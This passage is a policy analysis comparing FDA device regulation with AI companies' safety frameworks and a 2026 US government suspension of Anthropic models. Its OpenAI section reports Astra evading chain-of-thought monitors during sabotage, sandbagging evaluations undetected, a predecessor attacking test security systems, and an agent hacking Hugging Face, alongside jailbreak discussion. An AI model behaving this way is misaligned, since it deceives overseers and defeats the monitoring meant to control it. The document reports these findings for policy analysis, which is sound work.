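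The FDA may publish guidelines once it already understands a kind of device, in which case approval would have become faster even without them. Looser rules can also help small firms. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2023) compared kinds of device for which the FDA had relaxed its requirements with kinds for which it had not. Where the FDA had relaxed them, firms produced more and better new technology, more firms entered the market, and the gains were largest among smaller firms with less experience of regulation. Rogers' result supports reducing requirements, whereas Stern's supports stating them early.

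AI companies mostly do not wait for approval before releasing a model, so they do not face the delay Stern describes. A closer parallel is the downstream developer that is first to build a new kind of product on a model and has to find out whether the usage policy allows it. If the AI company publishes its answer instead of replying privately, every later developer saves that effort, much as later device makers do.

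Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, used a news-based index of policy uncertainty and found a strong negative relationship between it and individual companies' investment in equipment and buildings. Recessions could explain this relationship, since they cause both uncertainty and low investment. Partly to address this, Gulen and Ion compared firms and found that investment fell significantly more at those whose spending was hard to reverse and at those that depended on government spending. The theory of waiting predicts this pattern, which a recession alone would not obviously produce.

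CFA Institute (2016), an association for investment professionals, describes further checks by Gulen and Ion, including models that trace how a jump in uncertainty affects investment over time. The models were used to estimate how long recovery takes, and they help explain why investment was slow to return after the 2008 financial crisis. Purdue University's *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (2017) also reports both short- and long-term effects. The damage from an unpredictable rule-maker may therefore outlast the unpredictable period.

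Gulen and Ion measured uncertainty about governments, so their result isn't direct evidence about AI suppliers, but the mechanism seems to carry over. A firm that spends money on prompts, tests and customer promises for one model can't resell them, and it depends on its supplier much as a defence contractor depends on the government. In Gulen and Ion's data, both features made firms more sensitive to uncertainty. This supports the prediction that the insurance firm will hold back when it can't trust its supplier's announcements, but it doesn't show by how much.

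### Approving updates in advance

Makers of medical devices with AI software used to have to apply to the FDA again for each significant improvement, or leave the software unchanged while hospitals bought new scanners and their patients changed. The predetermined change control plans that Rost describes let them make planned improvements without applying again each time. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains the details.

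The maker submits the plan with the application for the device. The plan covers the intended updates and their tests, the data and training methods for each update, and how the maker will change the labelling and tell users. An authorised plan becomes part of the device's official description, so the maker has to follow it exactly. Any change not in the plan, or any that fails its tests, needs a new application.

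For example, the plan for software that finds bleeding in brain scans might allow the maker to retrain it on scans from new makes of scanner, provided it still finds at least 92 per cent of bleeds in a fixed set of test scans.

| Update | In the plan? | Test result | What the maker may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on scans from a new make of scanner | Yes | 94% | Release it without a new application |
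| Retrain on scans from a second new make | Yes | 91% | Keep the old version or apply again |
| Add the detection of skull fractures | No | Not relevant | Apply again |

Hospitals do not know when an update will come, but they know which kinds are possible and what requirements each must meet first. RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA added a section on version control when it first finalised the guidance in December 2024. The guidance is not binding, but it is based on a section of US law that lets the FDA authorise plans for such updates.

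An AI company's plan for a general model might cover safety fixes and faster serving, with a promise that neither will lower the model's score on a public set of tests by more than a stated amount. Any other change would require a new model name and a notice period. Customers could check the promise about test scores, unlike a general assurance about quality.

This is harder for AI companies than for device makers. The brain-scan software has one job, so the FDA and the maker can agree on a test that covers it. A general model has millions of uses, and a company that keeps its model's score steady on public tests may still break the insurance firm's claims sorting. The company could partly solve this by letting large customers add their own test cases, but smaller firms would have to rely on those cases resembling their own.

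Device makers and AI companies also have different incentives. A device maker accepts limits on its updates because it then doesn't have to file a new application for each one. An AI company can already update its models without asking anyone, so a plan would restrict it somewhat and save it no paperwork. It might still write one to win customers who need stability, such as hospitals and banks. A regulator that began to require approval for major updates could also offer exemptions to companies with a good plan.

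## Case reports: company safety rules under pressure

An AI company writes and interprets its own safety framework and can withdraw its commitments, whereas the maker of a medical device can't loosen an authorised change plan by itself. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew a pledge to pause, OpenAI applied one of its capability thresholds to a new model, and Anthropic then had to judge whether it had crossed one of its own thresholds.

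### How Anthropic's pledge to pause wore away

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), dated 19 September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). More capable models, such as one that could help somebody make a biological weapon, would need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards instead of ASL-2. Anthropic promised to pause if a model became that capable before the safeguards were ready. The policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because Anthropic did not yet know what such models would be like. The promise to pause therefore depended partly on requirements that had not been written.

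In February 2026 Anthropic said it had hoped the policy would lead its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and rivals to adopt similar rules. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic had hoped to use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act as well. It had also hoped that governments would be helping by the time models needed protection against attacks by states, which one company probably could not provide.

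Anthropic weakened the pledge before dropping it. When it issued version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024, it reported four small lapses under version 1.0. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. Version 2.0 extended the interval between tests to six months and replaced a commitment to pause with a promise to reduce interim risk promptly.

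In May 2025 Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards and also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The old standard did not require Anthropic to stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new one also excluded sophisticated insiders with no state behind them, and less skilled insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor and published it with a redline. The change may have been a sensible correction, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic could have met the old standard.

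On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it liked. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, so it owed one for Opus 4.6 whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision, it replaced the whole policy.

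### Why Anthropic withdrew the pledge, and what it offered instead

One of the three reasons Anthropic gave for version 3.0 was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

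Governments had also moved slowly and were putting competitiveness first. The safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, called protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and thought it would probably need help from national security agencies.

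Ambiguity is the weaker of these two reasons for the change. It justifies rewriting a threshold, but it did not stop Anthropic from keeping its word at ASL-3, where it treated doubtful cases as if the model had crossed the line and put the safeguards in place at what it calls reasonable cost. The impossibility of the later safeguards is the stronger reason. If no company can meet a security standard, then promising to pause until it is met means promising to stop for a long time. Anthropic had made that promise in 2023 and was no longer willing to keep it alone while rivals carried on.

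The new policy relies on publicity. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and grades its own progress on them. One goal is to build an automated method of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme do. On 2 April, 37 days after version 3.0 took effect, it declared two goals complete, which were to launch ambitious research projects on security and to write an internal report on data retention. A company can meet goals like these quickly because they only require it to begin a project or finish a document. Anthropic replaced the first with more detailed goals for the projects, which will be a better test.

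Anthropic also promised a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the danger from its models and how far its protections fall short of what it recommends for the industry. In some circumstances, outside experts chosen by Anthropic must review the report. Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require a review, although it was running trials. Version 3.2, in April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, request a review and approve the choice of reviewers. The Trust is part of Anthropic's structure, but its approval makes it harder for managers to pick a friendly reviewer.

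Some of Anthropic's remaining intentions depend on what its competitors do. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks appropriate. It could already do so, and this freedom gives outsiders less assurance than a duty to pause would. Versions 3.3 and 3.4 followed in May and July.

### Broken promise or honest revision?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Someone might, for instance, have joined Anthropic because of the pledge, or argued against regulation because a leading company had already bound itself, and neither decision is easy to reverse.

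Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect, which gave these people no time to respond. It gave customers 35 days' notice of its revised usage policy that autumn. Its explanation for version 3.0 doesn't suggest an emergency that ruled out a month of consultation. The pledge to pause was valuable mainly because it was meant to hold when pausing became expensive. Anthropic's general warning that the RSP is a living document and may change takes away most of that value.

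Anthropic replies that it could have kept the pledge in name. Since it had never defined ASL-4 and ASL-5, it could have written definitions that were easy to meet, and it refused because this would have defeated the purpose of the policy. The argument is a good one as far as it goes. An empty definition would have left the word "pause" in the document and misled anyone who did not study the safeguards behind it, while the open withdrawal let critics attack it the same week. (The openness had limits, as Zhu's count of unannounced changes in version 3.0 found.)

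*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who developed the idea of such policies with METR in 2023, also defends the change by appealing to the original goals, the most important of which was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. On this view, a difficult requirement speeds up that work only if companies can achieve it.

Both defences compare version 3.0 with a bad alternative. Anthropic could instead have kept the duty to pause for the levels it had already defined, or promised to pause if its main rivals did. It could also have announced in February that the pledge would end in August. The timing fits the economists' account of fragile promises well. Anthropic says the policy had already influenced rivals' frameworks and new laws. It gave up the pledge after gaining these benefits and before it had to carry out the most demanding part.

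The new reports have nevertheless partly won over one critic, Mowshowitz, who had doubted that they would be worth much. After reading the August edition, he wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong, because Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed a lot of new information, some of it alarming. Readers of these reports learn more about Anthropic's models than the old policy required the company to disclose. But the old policy also set out what Anthropic would do about a danger, and a report on the present level of risk cannot replace that.

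### OpenAI applies its highest threshold

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the highest level, Critical, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than High, the level below.

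On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before. The company was introducing stricter security controls, including isolated test environments and better protection of the model's weights, and it paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them. Whenever Astra worked as an agent, monitors would read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and interrupt risky behaviour.

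By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file.

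OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. The pauses in its development had different causes and lengths. After an OpenAI agent hacked into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, although Astra had played no part in the attack. It then resumed smaller-scale work under tighter controls. For future versions of Astra, it kept on hold some larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The main run restarted on 28 August, but a few smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September.

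### Which steps came from the framework

The framework set some of these steps before Astra was built. It defined the Critical level and called for stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. The April 2025 edition also required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified which safeguards would be adequate. The table compares these rules with what OpenAI did.

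| Step | What OpenAI had settled beforehand | What it decided in the summer of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating Astra as Critical | The definition | Which tests counted as evidence |
| Two-week stop in some training | Nothing specific, since an incident led to it | Its length and which training it covered |
| Pause on Astra work below the new controls | That safeguards must apply during development | The controls themselves |
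| Hold on large training runs | The same | The new requirements and the restart date |
| Release on 3 September | That safeguards must sufficiently minimise severe harm | How much was sufficient |
| Limits on users | Nothing specific | Who gets access, and when tasks stop |

OpenAI had thus committed itself to act before release, but it wrote the detailed requirements for a model it already had. Anthropic had also left its highest safety levels undefined, and it withdrew the pledge before it had to define them. OpenAI wrote its requirements within weeks, under pressure from an incident and with a valuable product waiting, which gave it a strong incentive to choose requirements it could meet quickly.

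The release test left the most room for judgment. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on further layers, such as classifiers that screen requests, to catch the roughly one in twelve attempts that got past the model's own training. A reader of the framework could not have known in advance whether a refusal rate of 91.5 per cent, or of 80 per cent, would be enough.

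The evidence on whether Astra would misbehave on its own was mixed. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems open to attack to tempt them. With safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into those systems in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage. The monitoring that OpenAI had announced on 7 August therefore worked less well on Astra, the model it was introduced for. OpenAI disclosed this and released Astra anyway, arguing that it broke security rules less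 often overall.

On 28 September OpenAI also stopped the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. KTVU mentions no capability threshold, and OpenAI seems to have made an ordinary judgment that the model was not ready.

### What the safeguards cost users

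OpenAI first gave Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people who defend computer systems. Defenders who wanted to find flaws in their own software had to wait, although the 7 August announcement had already made the model's existence public.

OpenAI warned that its checks could slow, pause or stop other customers' legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, a user may be able to review the suspicious action and let the task continue. When a program calls the model through the API, the task stops.

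This difference hurts the insurance firm, whose software runs unattended overnight. Suppose the monitor wrongly stops one task in 1,000. If the firm sends each claim separately, it loses a few claims a night and can resend them. If its agent works through 200 tasks in sequence, each depending on the last, the chance of an interruption is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent a night, which is more than once a week on average. The firm could protect itself by saving progress after each step, but only if it knew about the stops before it designed the software.

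OpenAI published the warning two days before the release. The short notice did little harm because Astra was a new model that no firm had to adopt, and firms that stayed on an older model kept working as before. Such short notice would do more harm if OpenAI added the same monitor to a model that thousands of firms already used.

### Anthropic judges its own speed

A model can demonstrate the ability to take over a well-defended computer by doing it. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research, progress at double the normal rate, is harder to observe. Checking it requires choosing a measure of progress and a normal period for comparison, then separating the effect of AI from that of more staff and computing power.

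Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. Researchers who work twice as fast but have the same computing power may not double the rate of progress, so the threshold Anthropic chose will probably take longer to reach.

In May 2026 the evaluation organisation METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had drawn on a survey about the use of its models, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording. METR also pointed out that research could accelerate substantially before AI automated all of it.

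The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came with a list of changes to the RSP since the previous report, including a new version of this threshold. In the report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version that METR read. There it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

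METR calculated from one of the indicators in the private report that progress was 1.97 times as fast as normal. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was therefore literally true but hid how close the company was, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning.

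### What METR found, and what it could publish

METR published a larger study on the same day, 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes its main findings. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on a range of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

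METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, it attributed most of the acceleration, with a best guess of about 80 per cent, to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Staff mostly described AI as helping them and saw little research that it did entirely by itself.

The result does not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, because the confidence interval includes values above and below two. Anthropic also defined normal progress in version 3.0 by the years 2018 to 2024, while METR used a later period. If progress was already faster in METR's period, doubling that rate is a higher threshold than the one Anthropic originally defined. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the report and the RSP, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

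Readers cannot check much of this themselves. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public, and METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might have produced more argument instead of a clear answer.

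Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish explaining that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because publishing ways to speed up AI development could increase the danger that the threshold is meant to catch. But it also applies to any future evidence about this threshold, so the public will probably always have to rely on somebody's summary. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand the full report, which would let people outside the company and its chosen reviewer read it without making it public.

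METR had accepted tighter terms a few weeks before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. Anthropic has since announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms in future. The wider access METR had for its November reviews was more useful, because without it nobody outside Anthropic would have learned that the company's private estimate was less certain than its published one.

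### The threshold crossed and the release paused

On 10 November, in an amended securities filing for its share sale, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. This basis also let Anthropic accept that it had met the threshold without conceding that its August report had been wrong.

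If METR's suspicion about the July models is right, the statement came 118 days late. The delay would have mattered most for the safeguards due at that point, including monitoring of AI development inside the company and stronger protection against theft. No evidence has emerged that the delay led to harm.

The filing may also explain the timing. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and securities law penalises misleading statements to investors.

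On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic also moved the early training of its next model from November to January. It will use the six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect model weights. It will also wait 14 days before using any newly trained model for research on future ones. Amodei wrote that the setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays", and that the six-week delay was a precaution rather than a response to a particular danger.

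Anthropic paused nine months after giving up its duty to do so, despite strong pressure from investors not to. Its market value had reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading and then fallen to about $1.3 trillion. Defenders of version 3.0 can fairly point out that a company may still pause without a pledge.

A voluntary pause is harder for outsiders to plan around. The 2023 pledge made resuming conditional on having the required safeguards in place. News reports of Amodei's announcement mention no such condition for the release pause, so a downstream developer can't work out when the next model will come, and an investor can't tell what evidence would shorten the wait. The 14-day rule is easier to assess because it sets a fixed number that an evaluator inside the company could check. Anthropic could make the rule more useful by adding it to the RSP, where a redline would show any later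 change.

### When Anthropic reports a user to the police

Anthropic keeps much more discretion over when to tell the police about its users. Its privacy policy, in effect since 10 September 2026, allows it to disclose information if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* describes an arrest that followed a report from Anthropic. Investigators say that on 26 September a woman in Lee County, Florida, wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office, and that she mentioned a new gun the next day. She called the conversation a diary. According to the arrest report, Anthropic monitors chats for threatening content and passes serious cases to human reviewers, who reported this one to the police. The woman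 now faces a felony charge over a written threat of a mass shooting.

Few people would want Anthropic to ignore threatening messages. British Columbia is suing OpenAI for failing to warn the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, whose account the company had allegedly identified eight months before the attack. But a fixed duty to report every threat would flood the police with fiction, jokes and private anger, and publishing the exact phrases that trigger a review would help people evade it.

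Even so, users know very little about how Anthropic uses this power. In its report on government requests for late 2025, Anthropic applied a narrower test to emergency disclosures, requiring a danger of death or serious physical injury. The report lists no emergency requests from the police, but it does not count cases that Anthropic refers on its own initiative. In August, Anthropic told San Francisco police about a user who had threatened Amodei, and they made no arrest. Anthropic may well have been right to call them, but it was judging a threat to its own chief executive.

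Anthropic could publish how many users it reports, who makes the decision, and whether anyone reviews it afterwards, while still judging each case individually. People who confide private thoughts to Claude have more at stake in a public rule on reporting than most customers have in a notice period.

### Demonstrated and estimated thresholds

OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra within a day of forming them, while Anthropic took until November to accept a threshold that its July models may already have crossed. The kind of threshold probably explains part of the difference. OpenAI's staff could watch Astra break into a browser, but Anthropic's had to estimate a rate, and a small change in method could move the estimate across the threshold of two. If so, companies should base thresholds on abilities that can be demonstrated, where possible. Otherwise, they could add the buffer that Karnofsky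 recommends and promise to act at a lower estimate, such as 1.5.

That is a guess from two cases at two companies. The public also knows more about Anthropic's hesitation partly because Anthropic let METR study its private estimates, and no outside evaluator published a comparable study of OpenAI's. A company that crossed a threshold and told nobody would not appear in a collection of cases like this one.

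These cases show that publishing a safety promise does not alone make it firm, since a company can withdraw its most prominent one in a day. They also show that a company can delay a valuable model under its own rules, and that another can pause without having promised to. Nobody can say what either company would have done without a framework, because the Hugging Face incident had already put both under pressure. OpenAI would probably have stopped training for two weeks anyway.

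## Case reports: government intervention without published rules

A government can also cut customers off from an AI model. By June 2026 the United States had intervened without publishing a test for when a model is too dangerous to release. Neither AI companies nor the firms building on their models could predict what would trigger an intervention.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government's first refusal was informal. Anthropic's Mythos model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company had given it only to selected partners who could use it to secure important systems. In the spring, Anthropic wanted to give more companies access. The White House said no and Anthropic complied, according to Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, which questions whether the White House had the legal power to refuse. The policy analyst Neil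 Chilson thought the refusal did little harm but warned that informal decisions favour well-connected companies.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its new Mythos 5 model with safeguards for general use. It passes certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to another model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

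Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to block all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from Americans, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available.

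The two sides gave different accounts of what led to the letter. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, had reportedly shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, said that this jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

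Outsiders could not check either account. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, pointed out that almost everything public was second-hand, and much of it came from people with a stake in the outcome. One report, based on a single source, gave a different reason for the order, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

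On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some approved organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that in return Anthropic promised to address security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*), although no American law required anyone to approve a model before its release.

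### The law behind the letter

Bloomberg published the letter four days after Anthropic received it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, uses these letters to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new regulation. The bureau had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

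The Commerce Department cited two provisions. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered the citizens of every foreign country. The department did not name any military-intelligence use that the models made possible. The second is a section of the Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)) that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

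Even if the models were a controlled technology, the department had to show that using one counts as an export. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. In 2016 the bureau explained that briefly seeing an item, or having potential access to it, is not necessarily a release. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The bureau has treated cloud computing, which works in much the same way, as a service outside these rules.

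The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned about this. The Harvard article answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the bureau does not count sharing that version as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably should not make giving someone access to a model a deemed export.

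Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government. Rozenshtein, a law professor writing for the legal site Lawfare before the letter became public, distinguished three things the government might control.

- The model's weights are clearly technology. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only foreign employees, some of whom the company might need to fix the safeguards.
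- Some of the model's answers might count as technology too, since the regulations include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks.
- Any use of the model by a foreigner is the hardest to call an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, because they had not traditionally covered it.

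The published letter applied the licence requirement to the models themselves and did not mention individual answers, so the second, more promising argument does not support the requirement as written. On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued the government, arguing that giving people access to a model is not an export. The department lifted the controls a week later.

### Speed and procedure

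Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, defended the order before a House committee. He said that the government makes "its own independent assessments" of the risks of frontier models, and that the decision did not rest on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised the jailbreak with the White House. Kessler said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for the assessment. No other department formally reviewed the letter, although the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications.

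An unnamed official told Axios that Fable had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. This is a serious argument for acting quickly. If a model really does help attackers break into computers, months of consultation would give them months to use it, and nobody can undo an attack. Ordinary legal procedures are too slow to prevent this, which is the usual argument for discretion.

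However, it does not explain the secrecy. The department could have sent the letter on Friday and published its reasons, without the technical details, the following week. It could also have stated in advance what it would treat as an emergency. By Anthropic's account, the government had tested Fable before launch, so it could have objected before the model had users, though Amazon's report may have given it new information.

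Anthropic objected to the standard as well as the procedure. It argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, under a process set out in law that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Anthropic had reason to object, having just lost its best product, but it had asked for such a law before the letter. Days earlier, Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

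The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, judged the order by principles close to Fuller's. It objected that the public learned of the order from Anthropic rather than the government, and that companies could not have adjusted their conduct beforehand because hardly anyone expected export law to apply to a chatbot. It also argued that if advanced hacking ability was the reason, the government should have sent letters to other developers too. Cato's writer often works with Rozenshtein, so their shared view that Congress should pass a law is not fully independent. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* started from the opposite position, that frontier models probably need licensing, but reached a similar conclusion. It called the order "the worst version" of licensing, arbitrary and imposed after release.

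Hoefer found a more basic gap. A government could restrict a model because it lets an adversary do something new, or because it has a sensitive ability, even if other models have it too. The first test would lead to few restrictions, but it requires officials to know what every other available model can do. The second is easier to apply and could cover nearly every frontier model. Supporters of the second test argue that a danger may have spread too far to contain by the time anyone has proved it is new.

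The Fable case does not show which test the government used. Restricting Fable alone fits both tests if Sacks was right about the cyberweapon, but neither if Anthropic was right that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. Hoefer notes that the Commerce Department already tests frontier models under agreements with the main developers, and it signed new ones in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The department has no published standard that links the results to consequences.

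Members of both parties pressed Kessler on this. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major decisions increasingly came as private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation does not mean more national security.

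### What downstream developers lost

India is Claude's second-largest market, and Mint, an Indian business newspaper, asked users there about the shutdown. Suvrankar Datta's laboratory at Ashoka University had built its own medical tests and was about to test Fable on them. It dropped the plan and went back to Opus 4.8. Aryan Grover, whose startup builds software for lawyers, feared that Anthropic would relaunch Fable for Americans only, leaving his team to compete using a weaker model. Another founder, Akshat Jain, was relieved that the shutdown came only three days after the launch. After a month, he said, firms would have hired people, set budgets and built their work around the model.

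These worries came from a few founders in the first days of the shutdown and don't measure actual losses. The losses were probably small because Fable was so new, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen if a government withdrew a model that firms had used for a year. To protect themselves, some founders suggested using models with public weights. Aditya Verma, of the astrology company Astroyogi, said those models still lag in several areas and that his company spreads its work over several suppliers instead.

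An insurance firm whose software switched automatically to the newest Claude model could have found it not working overnight, while a firm that had pinned its software to Opus 4.8 would have noticed no change. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, advised affected companies to look for such automatic upgrades and for hidden links to Fable in other suppliers' tools. It also warned them to check customer commitments, testing procedures and industry rules before moving work to another model. A firm with foreign staff might itself be exporting the model by letting them use it.

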